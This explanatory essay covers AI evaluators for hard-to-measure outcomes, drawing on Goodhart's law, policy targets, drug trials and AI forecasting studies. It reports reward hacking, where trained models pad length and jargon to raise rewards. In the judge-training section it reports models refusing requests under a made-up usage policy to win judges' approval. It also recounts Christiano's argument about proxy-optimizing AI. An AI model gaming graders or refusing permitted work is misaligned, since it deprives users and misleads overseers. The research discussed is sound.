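# Using AI to evaluate long-horizon and hard-to-measure outcomes

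## What makes an outcome hard to measure, and what an AI evaluator would do

Governments, companies and AI developers often have to judge their actions by results they cannot measure promptly. A school reform may take a decade to show in its pupils' lives, and a person who follows career advice never sees how the other choice would have gone. A hard-to-measure outcome is a result that matters but cannot be measured promptly and in an agreed way, because it is delayed, unobserved or disputed. Institutions usually measure a proxy in its place, such as test scores for education or reported crimes for safety.

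One proposed remedy is to use an AI evaluator, which is any AI system that forecasts, scores or judges an outcome. The hope is that an institution could base decisions on an estimate of what it cares about, even a rough one, and rely less on what it can easily count. The circularity objection is that developers build these systems using quick, easy checks, and so pass on the bias the systems are meant to correct.

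### Two cases

Suppose a city pays for a twelve-week course in bookkeeping and office software for residents who have lost their jobs, and the council decides every spring whether to renew it. Suppose also that a 41-year-old schoolteacher asks an AI assistant whether she should leave teaching. The assistant goes through her options and leans toward her staying one more year. The company that provides the assistant wants to know whether that was good advice.

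| | Measurable within a month of the last class or the conversation | What matters |
|---|---|---|
| The city's job-training programme | Attendance; cost per place; marks on the final test; participants' satisfaction; how many have found any job at all | Whether participants have better-paid and steadier work in five or ten years than they would have had without the course; whether they took jobs that other residents would have got; whether the money would have done more good elsewhere |
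| The assistant's advice to the teacher | Her rating of the answer; whether she came back; whether the pension and tuition figures in the answer were right | Whether her working life goes better than it would have on the other path; whether she understood the choice; whether she would approve of the advice after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through |

The middle column has some value, because a course that nobody attends cannot help anyone and wrong pension figures lead to bad advice. Some of its entries, such as the pension figures, are checkable signals, features that someone can verify quickly and easily. But every entry in the middle column can look good while the right-hand column goes badly. Something like this seems to have happened in Poland, where the Stanford economist Susan Athey worked on tests of digital-skills programmes for women. *How AI and Causal Inference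 Are Changing the Way We Understand Impact* (Yarowsky, 2025) reports that programmes that seemed effective in the short term often did little for the women's long-term mobility or their access to better jobs. It is a brief account of a lecture and gives no effect sizes, so it is evidence that the gap occurs but not of how large it usually is.

### Delay, missing observation and dispute

Some outcomes are hard to measure because of delay. A tax office could eventually look up what this year's trainees earn in 2036, but that information doesn't exist yet. The time between a judgment and when we can know whether it was correct is the judgment's horizon. The remedy is to forecast the earnings, or to find an early indicator that correlated with later earnings in past groups of trainees. Either way, somebody should write the forecast down so that it can be scored once the actual earnings are known.

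Waiting longer does not supply a missing observation. Suppose that 62 of 100 participants have work a year after the course. The city still doesn't know what the course did, because nobody saw how those 100 people would have fared without it. If 200 people apply for the 100 places and the city draws lots, it can estimate that missing outcome from the applicants who missed out. If 54 of the 100 who missed out have work after a year, the estimated effect is 8 percentage points. With groups this small, the standard error is about 7 points, so luck alone could easily produce such a gap. Athey's own methods also estimate for whom a programme works and under what conditions, whereas a simple comparison gives only the average effect.

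The teacher's case is harder in this respect, because nobody can observe how her life would have gone with different advice. A company could randomize the style of advice across thousands of users and learn which style does better on average, but no one will ever be able to check an AI system's estimate of what would have happened to her in particular.

Dispute differs from the other difficulties because it can persist with complete information. Even if the council had every participant's earnings for thirty years and a perfect comparison group, one member might still want the highest average wage, another the most people off public benefits, and a third the most help for those whom employers turn away. Someone with the standing to choose between these goals has to do so, or the city needs a procedure for finding out what its residents would endorse. Yarowsky reports Athey's related point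 that deciding what to quantify is not neutral and reflects the priorities of whoever decides. The decision to renew the course might quite often be the same under every councillor's definition of success, and an AI evaluator could check this by scoring the course under each one.

Each difficulty needs its own remedy. Assigning places by lottery provides a comparison, but researchers must still wait ten years to see ten-year outcomes. An accurate forecast of wages doesn't help if people disagree about whether wages are the right goal. The city and the teacher face all three difficulties at once, which is a large part of why people use the satisfaction score.

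### Why measurable goals may win

Institutions already favour results they can count. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped invent the training of language models on human ratings, argues that machine learning will strengthen this tendency. He compares persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice, with helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A persuader can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for an action that will sway him. Someone trying to help Bob decide gets no quick result to learn from, so they have to understand why a given kind of help leads to good outcomes. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between improving reported life satisfaction and helping someone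 live a good life.

The argument is roughly that trial and error works for any goal that can be measured over a short time. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, because a computer can search through far more strategies than a campaign staff could test. Goals that require understanding benefit less, so people who pursue measurable goals pull ahead of those who don't. A reply in the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic ai* clarifies that this does not assume fiercer competition than before, only that measurable goals become relatively easier to pursue. People will notice when proxies go wrong and fix them, and Christiano expects the fixes to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to fix by reasoning directly. Fixing it then also takes trial and error, which again requires a measurable goal.

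All of this can happen with an AI that does what it is told. The post's second part deals with AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but Christiano writes in the comments that the only problem in the first part is specifying goals. His example is a system whose objective is to act so that people who later watch videos of the results will rate them acceptable. Such a system would probably avoid killing anybody. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because viewers could only see the problem if they understood facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

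The post offers an argument but no data, and the step about repair looks weakest. Companies do repair proxies. For example, YouTube's recommendation system first maximized clicks, and YouTube later modified it to learn from human feedback. Carl Shulman, replying in the same thread, thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse things like click-maximizing manipulation. Christiano's own median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. So the disagreement is mostly over whether repair can keep pace, and the case for AI evaluators depends on it doing so. Christiano now seems to have limited confidence that they will be enough. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view: better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single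 current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, which is a much harder task than evaluating a bookkeeping course.

Proxies tend to fail under pressure, a pattern called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Campbell's law makes a similar point about social statistics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the mildest mechanism with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest recruit is probably not the best one. The problem gets worse when hard selection reaches cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal, or when people who know the measure start to game it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024)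 models the simplest version as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. If ξ follows a normal distribution, choosing the highest M still tends to pick out a good G, though a less good one than M suggests. If ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of G, so that extreme errors are more common than equally extreme values of G, then among the top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. A city that picks the best of five courses by satisfaction score is probably safe, but one that lets software search ten thousand course designs for the highest score may not be.

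### How a language model comes to act as a judge

One kind of AI evaluator is the AI judge, a language model used to grade or compare texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context for the evaluation, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. General-purpose models can do this without special preparation, so we need to know how developers make them to understand what their verdicts are based on.

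In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Such collections contain texts like book reviews, marking schemes, court judgments and programme evaluations, so the model learns a great deal about how people assess things. But pretraining does not push the model to assess things well, and if it is given the opening of a foolish review, it will continue in the same way.

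The next method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then they adjust the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is itself a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that high proxy scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then leads to kinds of answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton complained in Toronto in November 2026 that the method gives a system an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to help people. In the teacher's case, a rater judges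 the assistant's answer within minutes and never learns how her career went, so a high score may not mean that the answer helped her.

Developers can do without raters when a computer can check the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives mathematics and coding as the usual domains, since a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Such rewards are reliable, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes, but they require an outcome that a program can check. They also measure only what the program checks. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded a small model for the number of its case citations, its legal jargon and its length. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. The reward kept rising with length beyond the limit on an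 answer's size, so the text filled the available space and the last line, which contained the "yes" or "no", was usually cut off. The fall in accuracy therefore does not clearly show that the model became worse at law. Few developers would choose so crude a reward, but a satisfaction score for a training course is not obviously much better.

Developers increasingly evaluate open-ended work by writing a rubric (a list of explicit criteria) and having an AI judge score each answer on every criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. AI judges therefore already shape other AI systems, even before cities use them to evaluate training programmes.

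The last ingredient is the grading prompt, which instructs a general model to act as a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common forms: score one answer from 1 to 10, choose the better of two answers, or grade an answer against a reference answer. A reference answer is a form of ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome used to score a judgment. There is no reference answer for the teacher, so only the first two forms are available, and both rely on the judge's own opinion.

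Some developers add a further round of training for the judging itself, in which they treat other models' judgments as the correct answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large model give each answer a score s from 0 to 9 and trained smaller judges to match it. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a judge that gave the score ŝ received a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, so a 6 where the large model had given a 9 still received 0.89. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with the median verdict of several leading models as the target.

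Liu and colleagues used their small judges to train other models. When the judges scored answers straight away, their marks for the trained models kept rising while the large model's marks began to fall. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's marks rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models were refusing the request, making up a usage policy that forbade it, and declaring the refusal appropriate. One small model that did this beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Those judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well detect the trick, but a strong judge's approval is still poor evidence of quality once someone has optimized for it.

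### The order of work

A city that wanted an AI evaluator for its course would first have to define the outcome, for example as participants' earnings after five years compared with those of similar residents who did not take the course. Without that definition, nobody could test whether the evaluator was right. Defining the outcome is harder in the teacher's case, because what counts as success is partly up to her.

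The city then chooses how to evaluate that outcome. It might use a forecast, a comparison group, an AI judge that reads case files, or a mixture of these. Before relying on the evaluator, the city tests it on past courses whose results are known and on new human judgments that were not used in its training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such held-out judgments, along with prompts designed to make the system fail, for any system optimized against a reward model. The tests will reveal errors, and the city corrects for them, perhaps by paying people to examine a small random sample of cases carefully and using their findings to adjust the AI's estimates for the rest. Finally, someone decides who may use the result and for what purpose. An estimate that is good enough for a course manager choosing between two textbooks may be far too weak for a council considering closing the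 programme.

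## What quantified policy evaluation missed before AI

Institutions evaluated policies by numbers long before AI, so there is already some evidence about what happens to goals that aren't quantified. Sometimes people neglected those goals, and sometimes they falsified the figures. In a trial of heart drugs, everyone was honest, but the measured signal was still badly misleading. In other cases, a crude target did a lot of good.

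### Why institutions turned to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules mostly when outsiders distrust them. French state engineers had enough prestige to rely on their own judgment. But railways, power companies and rival agencies contested the US Army Corps of Engineers' dams and levees, so the Corps developed increasingly strict rules for adding up costs and benefits. Such rules restrain favouritism, because an official cannot easily approve a friend's dam when its calculated costs exceed its benefits. They also let outsiders check the work. An applicant rejected from the city's bookkeeping course can contest a wrongly added score more easily than a caseworker's impression. Porter also saw a drawback, calling quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

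Robert McNamara, who became US defense secretary in 1961, brought this style of analysis to the Pentagon. His planning-programming-budgeting system grouped spending by purpose, so that analysts could compare Air Force and Navy missiles as ways of deterring the same attack. President Johnson required most civilian agencies to adopt the system in 1965, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. The method suited missiles fairly well, since each option had a cost and a plausible estimate of what it could destroy, but the State Department had much more trouble defining its output.

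The war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show progress. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and implausibly large, so officials introduced what they thought was a more conservative measure, the number of enemy bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then rated battalions by this count, and having bodies to count became a goal alongside controlling territory. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers, and the Army reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. The body count was surely not the only cause of the massacre. Still, anyone who compared the reported deaths with the captured weapons should have been worried. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61% of those who answered said the counts were often inflated.

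The social psychologist Donald Campbell used the body count as an example when he stated what people now call Campbell's law, originally a pair of "pessimistic laws". The more institutions use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Campbell's police example, both the figures and the work got worse. Some departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes failed to record complaints. Some also let burglars earn lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including ones they hadn't committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

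### How a bonus draws effort away

Work can get worse without any dishonesty. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model of this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, partly to settle an argument over whether schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. An employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a wage w = αx + β, where x is measured performance, β is fixed pay and α is the strength of the bonus. The employee chooses the efforts that maximize pay minus the personal cost of working. Attention is limited, so effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. People also enjoy work up to a point, so they do some without a bonus.

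Suppose a trainer on the city's course spends t₁ hours a week on practice for the final test, which the city can measure, and t₂ hours helping participants find suitable jobs, which it can't. Let her personal cost in pounds be

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 18(t₁ + t₂).

The third term means that time spent on one task raises the cost of an extra hour on the other, and the last represents her enjoyment of the work. The city pays α pounds for each hour's worth of improvement in test results. She adds hours to each task until one more would cost her what it pays, which gives t₁ + ½t₂ − 18 = α for practice and t₂ + ½t₁ − 18 = 0 for job help, so t₁ = 12 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 12 − 2α/3. Suppose participants gain £10 from an hour of practice and £30 from an hour of job help.

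| Bonus (α) | Hours of test practice | Hours of job help | Weekly value to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 12 | 12 | £480 |
| £6 | 20 | 8 | £440 |
| £12 | 28 | 4 | £400 |

With a £6 bonus, the trainer works four more hours and test results improve, but participants are worse off. Every two extra hours of practice displace one hour of job help, so however precise the tests are, the bonus can be worthwhile only if an hour of job help is worth less than two hours of practice.

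If the trainer doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of another hour of practice and another hour of job help, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much job help an extra hour of practice displaces. In the example, this gives 10 − 30 × ½ = −5. A negative bonus would reward the trainer for letting test results slip, which she could do without effort, so in practice it is best to pay no bonus.

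The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest when a valuable task goes unmeasured and competes with a measured one. In the extreme case, where effort can move freely between tasks and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best even for an employee who is indifferent to risk. Noisy measurement and dislike of risk also reduce the best bonus. A stronger bonus makes sense if the tasks help each other, or if nobody would do the unmeasured task anyway, since the bonus then has nothing to displace. An employer can also split the job, paying one trainer a bonus for test practice and another a fixed wage for job help.

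Around 1970, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. The contractors said in their defense that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test. Kentucky's results in the 1990s were less scandalous but probably more typical. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state's own test, which carried rewards and penalties for schools. Kentucky's pupils made no gain on a national reading test that had no rewards or penalties attached.

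The pressure sometimes helped pupils. David Deming and colleagues followed pupils who attended Texas schools in the 1990s until they were 25. In schools at risk of a low rating, pupils' scores rose, and they later earned more and were more likely to have finished a four-year degree. But low-scoring pupils in schools trying to win a higher rating ended up with less education and lower earnings. Officials could not have told from the scores alone which of these was happening.

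### A target that cost some patients their sight and probably saved others' lives

In England the government tried something similar with hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 it published a rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service (NHS) trust, the local body that runs such services. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, and chief executives of zero-star trusts risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of people waiting over a year for admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) shows that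 England was the only country in the United Kingdom to meet the target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The other countries had the same target but no star ratings.

Some of the reported improvement was false. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes an inspection that found a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2004–05 hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Other improvements were real but harmed other patients. Eye clinics in Bristol met their target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, hospitals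 also treated patients who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs.

Yet the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) compared actual waiting times in 2011–13 with an estimate of what they would have been without the target. More than 10% of patients left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the limit. The researchers estimated that the target cut the average wait by about 20 minutes and lowered the share of affected patients who died within a year from 9% to 8.7%. It also raised admissions by about 12% and costs by £95 per patient. The gains were largest for conditions such as sepsis and stroke and absent for several cancers, which suggests that they came from faster care.

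The size of the benefit is uncertain. The IFS figures imply a relative fall in deaths of about 3%, whereas *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published study, gives 14%. An earlier systematic review, cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, found no consistent improvement in clinical outcomes. Still, some benefit is plausible, and the multitask model helps explain why the eye patients fared so differently. Speed is part of good treatment for someone having a stroke, but in the eye clinics, new appointments and follow-ups competed for the same hours.

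The gains did not last. *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that hospitals have missed the four-hour target since 2013–14 and that the share of patients waiting twelve hours or more has tripled since before the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals get no credit under the target for hurrying a patient who has already waited five hours, though a shortage of free beds probably explains more of the rise in twelve-hour waits. For planned treatment, the goal is that 92% of patients wait less than 18 weeks. *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) puts the current figure at around 65%.

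### When the signal misleads honest people

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them, according to manufacturers' estimates reported in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989). The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the first proper test of whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

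The investigators first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only those patients entered the randomized comparison with a placebo. Measured by suppression of the extra beats, treatment had already succeeded in everyone in the comparison. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after ten months on average, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 22 people treated.

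Extra heartbeats are a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them does not repair the damage. As Maloney pointed out, drugs that suppress them can also cause lethal rhythms, although the investigators never established exactly how these two drugs killed people. An early signal can substitute for a later outcome only if a treatment's effect on the signal predicts its effect on the outcome. This is a much stronger condition than correlation between the signal and the outcome. It also applies to a surrogate index, which combines several early results to estimate a later one.

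It took random assignment and a count of deaths to reveal the problem, because doctors would not have noticed it from ordinary experience. A doctor with twenty such patients would have seen, on average, 1.5 deaths in ten months instead of 0.6, and heart patients die often enough for that to seem like bad luck.

### Do randomized trials have a streetlight problem?

Results like this help to explain why many economists wanted to test social policies in the same way. Critics accept that a trial can measure an effect well, but they worry about which effects researchers choose to measure. Martin Ravallion, a former research director at the World Bank, argued in *Should the Randomistas Rule?* (2009) that the policies researchers can randomize are an unrepresentative subset. Researchers can give textbooks to some schools and not others, but they cannot easily randomize a trunk road or a currency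 reform. If funders and journals prefer trials, economists will learn a great deal about small, separable programmes and much less about policies that may matter more.

This is the streetlight effect, looking where measurement is easy instead of where the answer lies. In 2010, the economist Angus Deaton wrote about researchers who let their method determine which effect they estimate. He thought this was worse than the old joke about the lamp post, because researchers have some control over where the light falls but let it fall anywhere and then announce that whatever it shows is what they were looking for. He also stressed that an average effect in one place does not show why a programme worked or whether it would work elsewhere. Medicine has this difficulty too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors extended the CAST result to patients with kinds of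 heart disease that the trial had not studied.

Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who later shared a Nobel prize for their experiments on poverty, replied that generalizing from one place to another is hard with every method, and that researchers can at least repeat an experiment somewhere new. They also thought that inventive researchers could randomize far more than the critics supposed, and later work supports this. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar randomized the introduction of a new system for paying welfare benefits across 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh with a combined population of 19 million.

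The trialists seem to have the stronger argument about any particular trial. But Ravallion's complaint is about the whole collection of trials, which can leave important questions unstudied even if many of the trials are good. The city can assign places on its course by lottery, but it has only one economy in which to test a new tax. An AI evaluator could forecast the effects of the tax as easily as those of the course, but there would be much less evidence to check the tax forecast against.

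### Warning signs for someone building an evaluator

The first thing to look for is unmeasured work that uses the same hours or money as the measured work. In Bristol this was the follow-up appointments, which anyone who knew how the clinics ran could have named in advance. People building an evaluator for the city's course should ask the trainers what work they would drop if only the score mattered.

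Another sign is a score that rises while a related measure, one that carries no rewards or penalties, stays flat. For Kentucky, the second measure was the national reading test, and for the NHS it was patient surveys. The comparison only works if the second measure is kept out of decisions about pay and renewal, which takes some restraint once people notice how informative it is.

Results that cluster just inside a threshold are also a good reason to inspect, though not enough to assume fraud. In the ambulance services, the cluster was evidence of altered records, but in emergency departments a similar one came with faster care and probably fewer deaths. Inspection was especially important in the NHS because trusts supplied much of the data on which the government rated them, and Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of it.

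An evaluator supported only by correlations in past data has the same gap in evidence that the heart drugs had before CAST. Suppose an AI judge reads case files from old courses and predicts participants' later earnings quite accurately. The city then redesigns the course to raise the judge's predictions. Nobody will know whether earnings will also rise until someone deliberately changes the features the judge responds to and measures what participants later earn.

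Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests making measures harder to game by keeping them secret, choosing them at random, using several at once or settling on them only after the work is done. Manheim acknowledges that people cannot contest a measure they haven't seen, and the chance to contest numbers was much of Porter's case for using them. Secrecy would add to this problem with a language model, whose verdict may already be hard for an outsider to check. The city could instead publish every outcome it might examine and choose at random afterwards which ones to use, so that a training provider could object to any of them but could not prepare for just one.

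## Forecasting the effects of a policy

The council has to vote on the bookkeeping course before anyone knows how its next participants will fare, so it would naturally ask an AI evaluator for a forecast. Forecasts have a big advantage over most other judgments about policy, because anyone can eventually check them against the results. Language models now do fairly well by this measure. They predict the results of economic trials with moderate errors, and they roughly match the best human forecasters on questions about current events. But a council wants to know what a policy would change, and even a perfectly accurate forecast of what will happen after a government adopts it can be badly misleading about that.

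### Asking a question that someone can score

The council can score a forecast only if the question names the intervention, the people it applies to, the outcome, the unit and the date. "Will the course work?" is too vague. Suppose 200 eligible people apply in spring 2027 and a lottery gives 100 of them a place. The council might ask how many percentage points higher the share in paid work on 1 June 2028 will be among the winners than among the other applicants. The question should also settle unclear cases, such as whether someone who wins a place but never attends counts as a winner. Trials usually count such people, because dropping them would make the two groups less comparable.

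The council should then ask for a distribution, not just a best guess. A common choice is the mean with the 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. The interval has to allow for chance variation in the trial as well as uncertainty about the course's effect. The lottery's standard error is about 7 points, so even someone who knew the true effect exactly would need an interval extending 9 points either side of it.

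The prompt can also prescribe steps. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has its own bots write down how long remains until the answer is known, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer before they give a probability. Metaculus also reminds them in the prompt that the world mostly changes slowly.

For yes-or-no questions, the usual score is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an AI evaluator gives a 70% probability that at least 60 of the 100 participants will have work, it scores 0.09 if they do and 0.49 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

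The square is there to make honesty pay. A forecaster who really believes the probability is q, but reports p, expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is p = q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The plain distance between p and o isn't proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

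To score a forecast of an effect's size, researchers can square the difference between the forecast and the result, but first they need a common unit for pounds, test marks and job rates. They usually divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies between people. If annual earnings have an SD of £10,000, a rise of £1,000 is an effect of 0.1 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome that holds for a share s of people, the SD is √(s(1 − s)). That is about 0.5 when 54% of people have work, so the 8-point gain in the earlier example is 0.16 SD. This makes errors comparable across outcomes, but it treats 0.1 SD of satisfaction as equal to 0.1 SD of earnings, which few councillors would accept.

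### Forecasting the results of economic trials

Economists often register a plan before they run a study, stating whom they will treat and what they will measure. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to language models and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. One model wrote the questions from the plans and another reviewed the questions, both without the finished papers. The forecasting models had no web search or other tools. For one question, the models forecast by how many percentage points a group of pricing schemes would change the probability that a randomly assigned visitor to a shop bought something. The screened sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of which report randomized trials.

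Vivalt could test each model fairly only on papers released after that model's cutoff. The results for the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, therefore come from 862 questions from 21 papers first released in May 2026 or later. Its median error was 0.053 SD, which would be a little under 3 percentage points in the share of course participants who are employed. The mean error was larger, at 0.098 SD, because the model missed by a lot on a few papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect of the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

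Those are weak benchmarks, since an official who knew the field would presumably beat them too. Vivalt also tried a more demanding benchmark on an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programmes, predicting each result from other studies of the same kind of programme and the same outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD, clearly larger than that of the AI forecasts. But the older collection contains different studies, which may be harder to predict.

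Some of the AI's apparent error is noise in the trials. Where standard errors were available, Vivalt subtracted their squares, which brought Astra's mean squared error down to about 0.015. Its square root is 0.12 SD, or roughly 6 percentage points for the job rate, slightly less than the lottery's standard error. If the course resembles the programmes in Vivalt's sample, a forecast might be about as informative as a small trial, and it would arrive a year earlier at almost no cost. This comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it is. Most effects in the sample are small, so even predicting zero every time gives an error of only 0.20 SD. A forecast is also most likely to fail when a programme has an unusual effect, which is when the trial would have been most useful.

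The city's choice of recent model doesn't seem to matter much. On the same 862 questions, four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic had mean squared errors of 0.023 or 0.024, and only the oldest, GPT-5.1, did clearly worse, at 0.030.

The models were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched how often the predicted events occurred. Their 80% intervals contained between 75% and 83% of results for every model except GPT-5.1, whose intervals contained 65%. Forecasts with wider intervals tended to have larger errors, so the city could use interval width to decide which programmes most need a trial. A city looking for programmes to pilot might prefer those with some chance of a large effect over those with the best average. Vivalt found that ranking programmes by the upper end of the interval, the 90th percentile, would replace between 21% and 40% of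 the top tenth.

The accuracy of the forecasts would mean little if the results were in the models' training data. Vivalt searched companion papers, conference talks, authors' web pages and news reports for earlier disclosures, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final set of papers, though they flagged some in papers that Vivalt excluded because the findings were already public. A model might fail to recognize a result from its training data, so another check is more convincing. Because leaked results should produce unusually accurate forecasts, Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one after another, up to about half the sample. The remaining forecasts still beat the average of the other papers.

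The bigger limitation is the choice of outcomes. The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but the analysis included only about one in ten. Most of the others had no single matching number in the finished paper. Some results couldn't be expressed in standard deviations, and others answered a somewhat different question from the one in the plan. So the sample holds only outcomes that were measured, reported and possible to standardize. Such a sample would rarely show whether the course's graduates took jobs from other residents, and accurate forecasts of the outcomes it includes are only indirect evidence of accuracy on those it leaves out. Vivalt also notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast, and forecasts did tend to be better when the plans were longer.

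### Simulated participants and human forecasters

Another method is to have a model play the participants in an experiment. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each version of an experiment, and took the difference in answers between versions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did, and the correlation stayed high for studies unpublished at the model's training cutoff. The correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

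GPT-4 was already old by 2026, so the method would probably do better with a newer model. But survey experiments usually record people's answers shortly after they read something, and finding steady work is a very different outcome. The predicted effects were also systematically too large. This matters little if the city only wants to choose the best of ten recruitment letters, since it only needs their order, but it matters a lot if the city wants to know whether the best letter is worth the cost of mailing.

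People also tend to overestimate effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts were too high on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. This error is easy to reduce with a record of past forecasts and results. If past forecasts were twice as large as the results, the city can halve the next one. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts in this way and giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before.

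They also found that expertise in a field did not make people's forecasts more accurate, and that more confident forecasters were less accurate. This weakens the case for the usual alternative to an AI evaluator, which is to ask a confident specialist.

### How AI compares with the best forecasters

On short-term questions, the best AI systems seem to have roughly caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. These comparisons need questions whose answers nobody knows yet, because in tests on past events, search results can leak the answer. Metaculus also points out that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know something works badly.

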